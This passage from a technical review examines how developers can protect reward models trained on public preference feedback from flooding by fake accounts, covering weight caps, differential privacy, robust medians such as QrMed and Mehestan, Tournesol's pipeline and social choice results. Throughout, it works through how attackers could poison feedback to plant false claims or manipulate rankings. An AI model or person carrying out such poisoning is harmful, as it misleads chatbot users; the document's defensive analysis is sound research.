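| Cap of 10 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Cap of 18 | 223 | 4,000 |
| Normalization, minimum of 10 ratings | 200 | 2,000 |

With a higher cap, the attacker needs more ratings but fewer accounts. The cap of 2 is harder to attack than the cap of 18 only when an account costs more than about 18 ratings. A cap of 10, the average level of activity, is never the hardest of the three to attack. To choose a cap, the developer therefore needs a rough idea of what accounts and ratings cost, as well as the distribution of honest activity.

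A minimum of 10 ratings does worse than a cap of 10, because it removes 500 honest people who would have opposed the attacker. The minimum can also change the outcome when nobody is attacking. Suppose 90 per cent of the light raters and 50 per cent of the heavy ones favour A. A still has 700 supporters out of 1,000, but after the developer excludes the light raters, A and B are tied.

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This is some evidence that excluding raters can change pooled results considerably, though they filtered raters by consistency rather than activity.

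A cap has much of the same effect as requiring a minimum number of ratings, but it excludes no one. With a cap of 10, a person who gives 2 ratings has a fifth of the maximum weight, and a new account has to give 10 ratings to reach the maximum. If a developer needs a minimum for other reasons, such as having enough ratings to check an account's behaviour, it should be low enough that most honest users reach it.

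### How privacy researchers choose a limit

The largest body of work on limiting each user's contribution comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a model would come out almost the same if one person's data were missing. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data. A training method $M$ has user-level differential privacy if, for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

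$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Developers achieve this by limiting how much any user can change the result and then adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Without a limit, they would have to add enough noise to hide the largest change any user could possibly make.

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, worked out the best limit for a simple sum. If user $i$ contributes $x_i$ and the limit is $T$, the expected error is at most

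$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\ x_i - T).$$

The first term is noise and the second is the amount the limit cuts off. Raising $T$ by one adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the noise and recovers one unit from every user above the limit, so it is worthwhile as long as more than $1/\varepsilon$ users are above it. The best limit is therefore the $\lceil 1/\varepsilon \rceil$-th largest contribution. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is the tenth largest, regardless of how many users the dataset has.

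This limit is far higher than the usual choices. Amin and colleagues tested it on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. A limit at the median would affect about 69,000 of them, and one at the 95th percentile about 6,900. Neither worked well across the range of privacy levels. In simulations of model training, too, the best limit affected only two to eight users.

Methods for choosing the limit vary. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, suggests starting at the median number of examples per user and tuning from there. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring advertising, resets the limit every day to a quantile of that day's activity. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for counts over a fixed set of categories, with error at most twice the best possible. *Bounding User Contributions for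 User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the limit that is best in the worst case and reports much lower errors than with the strategy of Amin and colleagues. However, *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the choice as an unsolved problem in practice.

These limits don't transfer directly to reward models, because Amin and colleagues count any departure from the pooled average as bias. If a developer wants the average over raters, pooling is biased and a low cap reduces the bias. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a private database system that returns an average of per-user averages. This can be completely different from the pooled average, but it didn't seem to introduce significant bias in practice. That is weak evidence that the choice between the two averages seldom matters, although database queries may be a poor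 guide to opinions about chatbots.

A flood can also raise a limit based on observed activity, because the attacker's accounts count towards that activity. If 60 fake accounts with 1,000 ratings each join the 1,000 honest raters with 10 each, the fake accounts are 5.7 per cent of the total. A cap at the 95th percentile then rises to 1,000 and lets through every fake rating. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten such accounts would be enough to raise the limit that Amin and colleagues recommend. The median wouldn't move until the attacker controlled about half of all accounts. A developer could also set the cap using raters whose identity is certain or data from before the attack. The cap should cover a rater's whole history, because an account limited to 10 ratings a day could still submit 3,650 in a year.

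Privacy researchers also choose between deleting a user's extra data and sampling users first. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares the two for fine-tuning language models, using the same number of samples for every user for simplicity. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) is closer to reward models because it protects which responses each user preferred. But it assumes that every user supplies the same number of preferences, so no limit is needed for users who supply more than others.

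### Whether a privacy guarantee stops flooding

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a model, so it may help a developer defend against flooding. Unlike a weight cap, it also limits how far a single comparison can move a neural network's parameters, a distance that otherwise has no fixed maximum. McMahan and colleagues therefore clip each user's update, shrinking it whenever it would move the model more than a set distance in one round. A developer could combine clipping with a weight cap.

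However, the formal guarantee is weak at the privacy levels that have been practical. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on data from 763,430 users. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training, about 17.5 per cent, but took roughly 60 times as much computation. Their $\varepsilon$ was 4.6, which would allow one user to make some outcome about 100 times more likely ($e^{4.6} \approx 100$). One user's real effect was probably much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

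The guarantee also weakens quickly when one person controls more accounts. With $k$ accounts, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where one account can change a probability by only about 10 per cent, 50 accounts can change it by a factor of nearly 150. Like equal weighting, the guarantee therefore protects a model far better from one very active account than from many fake ones.

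Enforcing any per-user limit also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to store who submitted what. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that this conflicts with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible.

### Weighted preferences in recent work

Sana and colleagues come closest to testing per-rater normalization in preference training. They trained Llama models with DPO, using 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters from PRISM. For one version, Soft Panel, they divided each rater's loss by that rater's number of comparisons and multiplied it by the rater's chance of selection in a lottery for a panel that matched the US population. For another, Hard Panel, they drew one such panel of 145 raters and trained only on their comparisons, giving each rater equal weight.

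GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, Soft Panel's answers beat the pooled model's 52.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 50.6 to 53.4), and Hard Panel's did so 61.8 per cent of the time.

Soft Panel produced a small but apparently real gain. We can't tell whether normalization helped, because Soft Panel also changed the demographic weights. One more training run, with equal weight per rater and no lottery, would separate the two effects.

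The larger Hard Panel gain is harder to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that Soft Panel's loss is what Hard Panel's would be on average over many lotteries, so it is strange that Hard Panel did so much better. The number of passes through the data may partly explain this. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which meant about 2 passes through the full dataset but about 20 through Hard Panel's 5,737 comparisons. A third model, trained on a US subset of PRISM without any lottery, made about 12 passes and came second. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps and the order stayed the same, but the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes and the US model about 7. They also drew only one panel, which might have been a lucky one.

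*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) weights individual comparisons instead of raters. It reduces a comparison's weight when a global reward model strongly favours the response that the rater rejected. This is meant to help learn a minority's distinctive preferences while limiting the effect of outliers. As a defence, it depends on the global model not already being shaped by a flood. If it were, honest comparisons would disagree with the model and lose weight.

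Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, avoid this by using a small set of trusted comparisons as the standard. They train a reward model, calculate how a slight change in each comparison's weight would affect the model's predictions on the trusted set, adjust the weights and repeat. In one experiment they mixed ordinary votes from Arena with votes that the site had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged votes could harm a model trained with equal weights, especially when they made up a large part of the data, but the learned weights restored performance in almost every case.

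This is direct evidence that weights can protect a reward model from bad votes. But Arena had already caught these bots, and subtler ones might be harder to learn to downweight. Driss and colleagues also have a version that can weight new data, but it uses only the text of the prompt and the two responses. It might filter out spam, but it can't detect that a thousand ordinary-looking comparisons came from the same account.

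## Fitting each rater separately and combining robustly

All the schemes so far put every comparison into one loss and differ only in the weights. A developer could instead estimate each rater's scores from that rater's comparisons alone, then combine the raters' scores with a rule that limits the influence of extreme scores. Each account then contributes one score for response X, whether it has compared X with Y 20 times or 2,000 times. The extra comparisons only make the estimate of that account's opinion more precise.

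Suppose the individual scores for a response are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and the median are both 6. If an attacker adds a score of 100, the mean rises to 21.7 but the median only to 6.5. Four attackers would raise the median to 8, the highest honest score. A fifth would raise it to 54 and a sixth to 100.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026) explain in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* that the mean of $n$ inputs has a breakdown point of $1/n$, while the median's approaches a half as $n$ grows. No rule can have a higher breakdown point than the median if it is translation equivariant, meaning that adding 10 to every input adds 10 to the result.

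The median's advantage is much smaller on a scale from 0 to 10. The attacker can then add at most a 10, which raises the mean to 6.7, hardly more than the median. But scores fitted to comparisons have no natural limits. If a rater always prefers X to Y, as with the claim about the invented animal, the gap between their scores grows until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

### Items that only attackers have rated

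The median works only if honest raters are the majority on each item, and a large site will have many items that no honest person has rated. If a single account has rated an item, the mean and the median both equal that account's score. Reducing the account's weight changes nothing, because a weighted average of one number is that number. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this situation.

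Their security condition is Lipschitz resilience. A rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater never changes any item's score by more than $L$. So $F$ fake accounts can't move a score by more than $F \times L$, even when they are the only raters.

The mean fails this condition because one rater can set it to any value. If $n$ honest scores average $m$, an attacker who wants a mean of $x$ submits $(n+1)x - nm$. For example, an attacker can lower the mean of a hundred scores from 5 to −20 by submitting −2,520.

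The median also fails to limit how far one rater can move the result. For any limit $L$, suppose half the raters give a score of 0 and the other half give $2L$. Every number from 0 to $2L$ is then a median, so Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to zero, which is 0. If one more rater gives $2L$, the median becomes $2L$. That rater has moved it by twice the limit, and this happens however many raters are on each side. The median royalty rule failed in the same way when listeners split 50 to 51.

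Their solution is the quadratically regularized median, or QrMed:

$$\text{QrMed}_L(\theta) = \arg\min_z\left[\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|\right],$$

where $\theta_n$ is rater $n$'s score for the item and the sum covers only raters who scored it. Without the first term, the minimum would be the ordinary median. The slope of the whole expression is

$$\frac{z}{L} + (\text{raters below } z) - (\text{raters above } z).$$

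Each rater therefore pulls the result towards their own score with a force of 1, however extreme that score is. The $z^2$ term pulls towards zero with a force of $z/L$, which grows with distance. If only one rater scores an item and gives it a 5, the two forces balance at $z = L$, so with $L = 0.1$ the item's score is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the rater had given 1,000. Ten raters who all give 5 bring the score to 1, and fifty bring it to 5.

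The proof of resilience uses the same forces. The slope rises by at least $1/L$ for every unit of $z$. Adding or removing a rater changes the slope by at most 1, so the point where the slope crosses zero moves by at most $L$.

In the table, honest raters give a score of 5, attackers give −1,000, and $L$ is 0.1.

| Honest raters | Attackers | Mean | Median | QrMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
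| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8 | −442 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 12 | −543 | −1,000 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 12 | −103 | 5 | 5.0 |

With ten honest raters, each attacker lowers QrMed by exactly 0.1, the most the guarantee allows. The ordinary median does better than QrMed against eight attackers but far worse against twelve. Once honest raters outnumber attackers by fifty, the attackers have no effect on QrMed.

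### What the pull towards zero costs

Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out that this kind of resilience means giving up exactness and equivariance. The table shows the loss of exactness, since ten people agree on 5 but the result is 1. Because QrMed is not equivariant, the 50 per cent limit on the breakdown point does not apply to it. An attacker with 99 per cent of the accounts can still move the score by at most $L$ per account.

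The pull doesn't have to be towards zero. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues generalise the rule to any anchor, which they interpret as a prior belief about the right answer. In the formula above, $L$ is the variance of that prior, so a small $L$ means that the developer is confident in the anchor and needs many raters to overturn it. (They write the first term as $z^2/L$, which pulls twice as hard for the same $L$.)

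Zero is a sensible anchor for a site that recommends videos, because a video that few people have rated then stays out of the recommendations. It's less suitable for a reward model. If a true answer and a false one both score near zero, the reward model barely distinguishes them. A developer could instead anchor each response to the score from a reward model trained only on screened raters. The fewer public raters a response had, the less their feedback could then move its score.

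Per-rater normalization weakened honest verdicts on A and B whenever the same people also rated other things. Combining scores item by item avoids this, because with QrMed a rater's opinion on one item counts fully however many others they rate. But the limit applies to each item separately, so an account that rates 10,000 neglected items can move every one of them by up to $L$. A developer could give such accounts less weight. Allouah and colleagues extend their guarantee to unequal weights, under which a rater with weight $w$ can move a score by at most $wL$. However, the more steeply weight falls with activity, the more it weakens the verdicts of honest people who rate many items.

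### Putting raters on one scale

Before combining scores, the developer has to adjust for some raters being harsher than others. Allouah and colleagues prove that methods that rescale each rater's scores in isolation, such as making them run from 0 to 1, cannot be relied on to recover even unanimous preferences when raters score only some of the items.

Their proof uses an example in which item number $a$ is worth $a$ points to every rater. Each rater scores items 1, 2 and one other. Rescaling gives a rater whose third item is number 3 scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a rater whose third item is number 11 scores of 0, 0.1 and 1. Every item after the second therefore gets the top score. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the final scores and the true ones falls to zero, even though all the raters are honest and agree with each other.

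Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, solves this by comparing raters on the items they have in common. It also begins by rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the gap between items 1 and 2 is 0.5 for the first rater and 0.1 for the second, so Mehestan stretches the second rater's scores by a factor of five relative to the first's. Item 11 now scores five times as high as item 3, which is correct when item 1 is at zero. Next, Mehestan shifts each rater's scores up or down until raters agree on average about the items they share. Finally, it applies QrMed to each item.

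These comparisons create a new vulnerability because every rater now influences everyone else's scale. Fake accounts could submit almost equal scores for two items that an honest rater considers very different. If Mehestan averaged the ratios, it would shrink the honest rater's scale and treat their strong preferences as near-indifference.

Mehestan therefore averages the ratios and shifts with another new rule, the Lipschitz-robustified mean. Given $n$ values, the rule calculates their QrMed using $L/4$, moves any value more than $Ln/4$ from the QrMed to exactly that distance, and takes the mean. If $L = 0.1$, 400 values equal 1, and an attacker adds a single value of 1,000, the ordinary mean is about 3.5. The robust rule reduces the attacker's value to about 11, which gives a mean of 1.025.

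The permitted distance grows with the number of values, so the rule eventually stops clipping honest ones. If all values lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, it returns the exact mean once $n$ reaches $8\Delta/L$, which is 400 for values between −5 and 5. Mehestan needs the exact mean because raters who agree end up on the same scale only if the estimated ratios are consistent with one another. Each step uses $L/7$ so that the errors an attacker can cause across the steps total at most $L$.

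Mehestan provably recovers unanimous preferences, up to a change of scale, on two conditions. Every two raters must share at least two items that each of them scored differently, and every item must have more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between items}}{\text{smallest gap between items}}\right)^2$$

raters. For eleven items worth 1 to 11 points and $L = 0.1$, $N_0$ is 8,000. Halving $L$ gives twice the protection and doubles the number of raters needed. It isn't known whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer.

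Unanimity is also a weak requirement. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover what a majority agrees on when the rest disagree.

### Simulated attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 raters and 300 items. Honest raters all had the same true preferences, but each reported them on a randomly stretched and shifted scale and scored only some of the items. In some runs the missing scores were also biased, because half the raters never scored the best fifth of the items and the other half never scored the worst fifth. They then measured the correlation between the final scores and the true ones.

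The recovery theorem doesn't apply to this test. With 300 different scores, the largest gap is at least 299 times the smallest, so at $L = 0.1$ the formula requires more than seven million raters per item. Mehestan still recovered the preferences well once raters had scored enough items, so a close approximation seems to need far fewer raters. When raters had scored very few items, rescaling each rater to 0–1 and taking the median worked better than Mehestan, probably because too few raters had items in common.

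The attackers all submitted the same set of random scores, covering all 300 items. An honest rater scored about 24, so attackers who made up only 7.4 per cent of the raters would supply half the scores on a typical item. With no limit on $L$, Mehestan did poorly because the attackers could distort everyone's scale. It tolerated them better with $L = 0.1$, which made the results only slightly worse when there were no attackers.

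This is encouraging, but the attack was crude because random scores don't promote any particular item. A serious attacker would concentrate on neglected items or shrink opponents' scales. The simulation also left out sincere disagreement among raters, which is common in feedback on chatbots.

### Tournesol

Tournesol, a non-profit project, uses this approach on a public website where people compare YouTube videos. According to an early description, *Tournesol* (2021), contributors compared two videos on each of several quality criteria by placing a slider between them. The site then computed every contributor's scores and the global scores together by minimising a single loss.

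The site's software, Solidago, now splits the work into separate steps. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of the software's documentation, gives these defaults:

| Step | Method | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Spread trust from known accounts through vouching | Known accounts start at 0.8 |
| Individual scores | Fit each rater's comparisons separately | Prior standard deviation of 7 |
| Voting rights | Set each rater's weight on each video | Private judgements count half |
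| Scaling | Mehestan, then a common zero and spread | $L = 0.1$, at most 100 raters set the scale |
| Global scores | Regularized 20th percentile | $L = 0.1$ |
| Display | Squeeze scores into a fixed range | Maximum of 100 |

The individual scores come from a generalised Bradley-Terry model, which can use the slider's exact position. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of models. In Solidago's version, the probability of a slider position $r$ between −1 and 1 is proportional to $e^{r(\theta_a - \theta_b)}$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the rater's scores for the two videos.

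With a prior standard deviation of 7, a single comparison at the end of the slider is enough to produce strong scores, about 5 for one video and −5 for the other. The individual models therefore provide little protection, and most of it has to come from the later steps, where a rater with one full vote should move the global score by only about 0.1.

Voting rights further limit how far unknown accounts can move a score. By default, Solidago seems to allow accounts with no trust a combined total of 2 votes on a video, plus a tenth of the trusted raters' total. On a video that no trusted person has rated, a thousand fake accounts would move the score by about 0.2. Without voting rights, they could move it by up to 100. Protection against flooding therefore depends on how well Tournesol can tell which accounts to trust.

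Solidago also replaces the median with the 20th percentile. Ignoring the pull towards zero, a video gets a high score only if about 80 per cent of the voting weight supports it. This makes it hard to promote a video by flooding but easier to suppress one, since an attacker needs only about 20 per cent of the weight to hold a score down.

That tradeoff may suit Tournesol, because a bad recommendation can do more harm than a missed one. It would help a reward model much less, because only score differences matter there, and an attacker who can't raise a false answer's score can lower the true answer's score instead.

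### Too few comparisons for a model each

Tournesol works because many people can rate the same video. Chatbot users write their own prompts and receive newly generated responses, so two users seldom judge the same text. With one rater per response, QrMed would keep every score within $L$ of zero, and Mehestan would have no shared items for setting the scales.

A reward model can score text that nobody has rated, so a developer could train a separate one for each rater, have all of them score the same response, and combine the results. Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a method designed to leave raters little to gain from misreporting, takes a median of separately fitted reward parameters. But most raters supply too little data to train a separate model.

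The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how large the problem is. In its simplest form, a reward model is

$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of numbers, or features, that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $\eta$ assigns a weight to each. The list has 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The average rater in the PRISM experiment described earlier supplied 41 comparisons. With so many more weights than comparisons, a model could usually fit any pattern of 41 answers perfectly, including random clicks.

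Using fewer features would help. Tournesol's usual models can't score a video that a rater has never compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that can, using features of the items. This version improved accuracy, especially when data were limited.

Under certain conditions on the features, their version also guarantees that preferring one response to another raises the first one's score and lowers the second's. Many preference models, including large language models, lack this guarantee. Without it, an honest rater who opposes a planted claim could end up helping it.

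Developers could also get more information from each rater by combining comparisons with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. SCoRa, a 2026 method by Fageot and colleagues, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at a neutral level, and learns where that level is. In their simulations, when the order of the best items mattered most, splitting a budget between both kinds of feedback worked better than spending it all on one.

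SCoRa also has a Lipschitz resilience guarantee, but it limits the effect of each comparison or rating, not of each rater. If a developer pooled everybody's data to fit a single SCoRa model, an account with 2,000 comparisons could have up to 2,000 times the effect allowed for one comparison. To limit each account's effect, the developer would have to fit raters separately or cap their weights.

### Sharing most of the model

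A more practical design shares one network across raters and fits a few parameters for each. For instance, each rater could have weights $\eta_0 + \delta_j$, where $\eta_0$ is common to all raters and a penalty keeps the personal adjustment $\delta_j$ small. Alternatively, the network could learn five common reward functions and give each rater a mixture of them. Forty-one comparisons might be enough to estimate the five mixture weights. Raj's scale correction needs only two parameters per rater.

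Sharing a common model also lets a flood distort every rater's individual model. Suppose one account floods the pooled comparisons that determine $\eta_0$, so that the common model scores a false claim 3 points above the truth. A thousand honest raters have never judged anything like this claim, so their personal adjustments don't affect its score. All thousand individual models therefore score the false claim 3 points above the truth before the robust rule is applied, and their median does too.

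Mehestan's guarantee doesn't cover this case. It limits what happens after each rater has submitted scores, and assumes that an attacker can't change the scores that other raters submit. The developer could train the common part with an influence cap, or leave out raters who have judged nothing similar to the response, though it would be difficult to decide what counts as similar.

The design with five shared functions might be more robust. If a group of fake accounts pushes an unusual opinion, training may devote one of the five functions to it. Honest raters would have almost no weight on that function, so a median across raters would ignore it. Or the flood could distort a function that honest raters also use. Predicting each rater's choices well doesn't show which of these would happen, because a model can predict an attacker's choices accurately even when those choices also affect what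 it learns about everyone else.

A guarantee is possible if the developer freezes the features and trains only the final weights, $\eta$. It doesn't even require a separate model for each rater. Add a penalty to the weighted loss from earlier:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta\rVert^2 + \sum_j w_j\sum_k \ell_{jk}(\eta).$$

Log-loss has a limited slope, like the absolute value in QrMed, so a single comparison can pull on $\eta$ only so hard. The proof for QrMed then carries over. If $B$ is the largest distance between the features of any two responses to the same prompt, removing a rater with total weight $W_j$ changes the difference between two such responses' scores by at most

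$$\frac{W_j B^2}{\lambda}.$$

Pooling does not limit $W_j$. If influence is capped at $c$, the change is at most $cB^2/\lambda$, so a cap and a penalty together give Lipschitz resilience.

The guarantee is useful only if the penalty is strong enough. In the earlier example of a planted claim, the attacker had a total weight of about 3.3 after normalization, and $B$ is 1 because the example has only one score difference. With the strong penalty, the formula limits the shift to 0.33 points, and the actual shift was about 0.15. With the weak penalty, the limit is 33 points, which is too high to offer any protection, and the attacker won easily with a shift of about 2.5. Like a smaller $L$, a stronger penalty also weakens honest opinions on subjects that few people have rated.

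Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too and the proof no longer holds. They could instead train the features on comparisons from screened raters, freeze those features, and let public feedback change only the final weights. The reward model would probably be less accurate on subjects the screened raters hadn't covered, but each public account would have a known limit on its influence.

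## What social choice theory says about limiting influence

Caps and penalties limit a rater's weight, or how far a rater can move a score. But users only see the chatbot's answer, and a small change in scores can sometimes change the answer completely. Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have proved several results about when this happens and what trade-offs come with preventing it.

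### When ratings are the voters

One of the field's basic conditions is anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity makes voters equal in an election, where everyone has one ballot of the same kind, but not in feedback, where some people submit many more comparisons than others. If a person with 10 comparisons swaps accounts with a person who has 2,000, pooled training produces the same reward model. Pooling is therefore anonymous, even though it gives the person with 2,000 comparisons 200 times the weight of the other.

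In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define a stricter condition, comparison-anonymity, which requires that the result also stay the same when two people swap only some of their comparisons, as long as neither ends up with circular preferences. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when it depends only on pairwise shares, the percentages of people who prefer each option to each of the others.

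Pooled training uses only the totals for each pair, so in effect it treats each rating as a voter. A rule that uses only these totals can't limit any one person's influence, because one account with 200 comparisons can produce the same totals as 200 accounts with one each. Per-rater normalization is anonymous but not comparison-anonymous, because a comparison's weight depends on how many comparisons its rater made. If the two people above swapped one comparison each, the weight of the comparison that moved to the more active account would drop from 1/10 to 1/2,000.

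### The Borda count inside Bradley-Terry

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training puts options in the same order as the Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair and every rater sampled equally often, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

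The reason is short. When the scores $r$ fit the data as well as possible, every option $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The left side is the model's predicted number of rivals that a random rater would rank below $a$, and the right side is the actual average, which is $a$'s Borda score. An option with a higher $r$ has a larger left side, so it must also have a higher Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this equation to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry did. In a small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

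Voters can manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their rankings. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses, in which 30 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B.

| Response | Average points if everyone is honest | Average points if B's supporters rank C above A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.85 |
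| B | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 |

B's supporters make B win by lying about their preference between two other options. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares, the lie moves A from about 0.15 points ahead of B to about 0.47 points behind.

The lie can backfire. If the three groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent instead, the lie lifts C to 1.05 points, just ahead of B's 1.00, and B's supporters end up with their last choice. To lie safely, they need a fair idea of how everyone else will vote.

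Lying also reduces the number of fake accounts that flooding requires. With the original shares and 100 raters who each compare every pair once, B needs 11 fake accounts to win if they rank the responses B, A, C, but only 6 if they rank them B, C, A, because the second ranking gives A no points.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as ones that always choose a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. A is the Condorcet winner in the honest example. But the same lie creates a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule needs a way to break it. Minimax, a well-known method, chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. B's worst result is 45 per cent, the highest of the three, so the lie again makes B win.

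A flood can also upset the even sampling that the Borda result requires. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how this could happen on a public leaderboard. If one model is very good at Amharic and its rivals can't process the language, a voter who wants to help that model can write every prompt in Amharic. Each vote would be sincere, so a check for dishonest votes wouldn't detect the problem.

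### Overruling a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, the reward model produces that ranking if it can.

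When the reward model can give any option any score, Bradley-Terry training has the properties of the Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 90 per cent prefer B to C. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but the Borda count ranks B first, with 1.3 points to A's 1.2.

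A real reward model has to score text that was not in its training data, so its scores can't all be set independently. Ge and colleagues study the simplest such model, a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that Bradley-Terry training of this model fails both conditions, even with every voter's complete ranking. Their example has three responses and a near-copy of each. Two groups of voters disagree about almost everything, but every voter prefers one copy to its original, and the trained model scores the original higher.

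Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this result in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a single voter. To put numbers on their example, let response $a$ have features (1, 0), $b$ have (0, 0) and $c$ have (−0.1, 0.1). A voter who weights the features 0.5 and 1 values the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.05. Suppose we train a reward model whose weight vector must have length 1. The first feature separates $a$ from the others by a wide margin, so training puts almost all the weight on it. The resulting scores are about 1.0, 0 and −0.09, which rank $c$ below $b$ even though the only voter prefers $c$.

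With several voters, no explicit budget is necessary, because training penalizes large weights wherever voters disagree, which limits the weights in much the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy note that comparisons in common directions, and comparisons between very different responses, can have the most influence on how training allocates the budget. They don't study flooding, but it seems to follow that an attacker could reverse a preference that everyone shares by submitting a great many comparisons about something else, none of which contradict it.

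More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights. They also show that it holds for weighted sums of features in an idealised case where the comparison vectors have equal length and are spread evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can fail even then.

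Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both conditions. It ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority, as far as the features allow, and never overrules a unanimous preference. Once a response has a majority over a rival, extra votes for it against that rival change nothing. An attacker therefore has to overturn majorities, which is easy only on close questions. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they did not try to outperform existing training.

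Pareto optimality gives almost no protection against flooding, because it applies only when everyone agrees, and a single fake account can break that agreement. Even among honest people, unanimity becomes unlikely as the number of raters grows. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters.

### Leaving raters nothing to gain by lying

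A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a method can do without this property. Its example is Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates how much each rater values each kind of response and then maximises the total.

In their worst case with eleven raters, ten value response X at just under 1 point each and Y at 0. The eleventh gets nothing from X and 0.01 from Y, so X should win by about 10 points to 0.01. But Y also has a lot of some feature nobody cares about, such as exclamation marks. The eleventh rater pretends to value exclamation marks and reports the largest value the method allows, 10. Y's reported total is now slightly higher than X's, so the chatbot gives an answer worth almost nothing to anyone.

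A rater can report a strong preference through comparisons alone. The more consistently someone chooses one response over another, the larger the gap between that person's fitted scores for the two, so a script that always gives the same answer would look like a person with a very strong preference.

The example is extreme because it requires honest raters' preferences to be only a tenth as strong as the method allows. Pooled training would also have resisted this attack. If each rater supplied the same number of comparisons, X would still win about 66 per cent of its comparisons with Y, because each comparison counts once however strongly the rater feels.

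Ignoring the strength of preferences can hurt minorities, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

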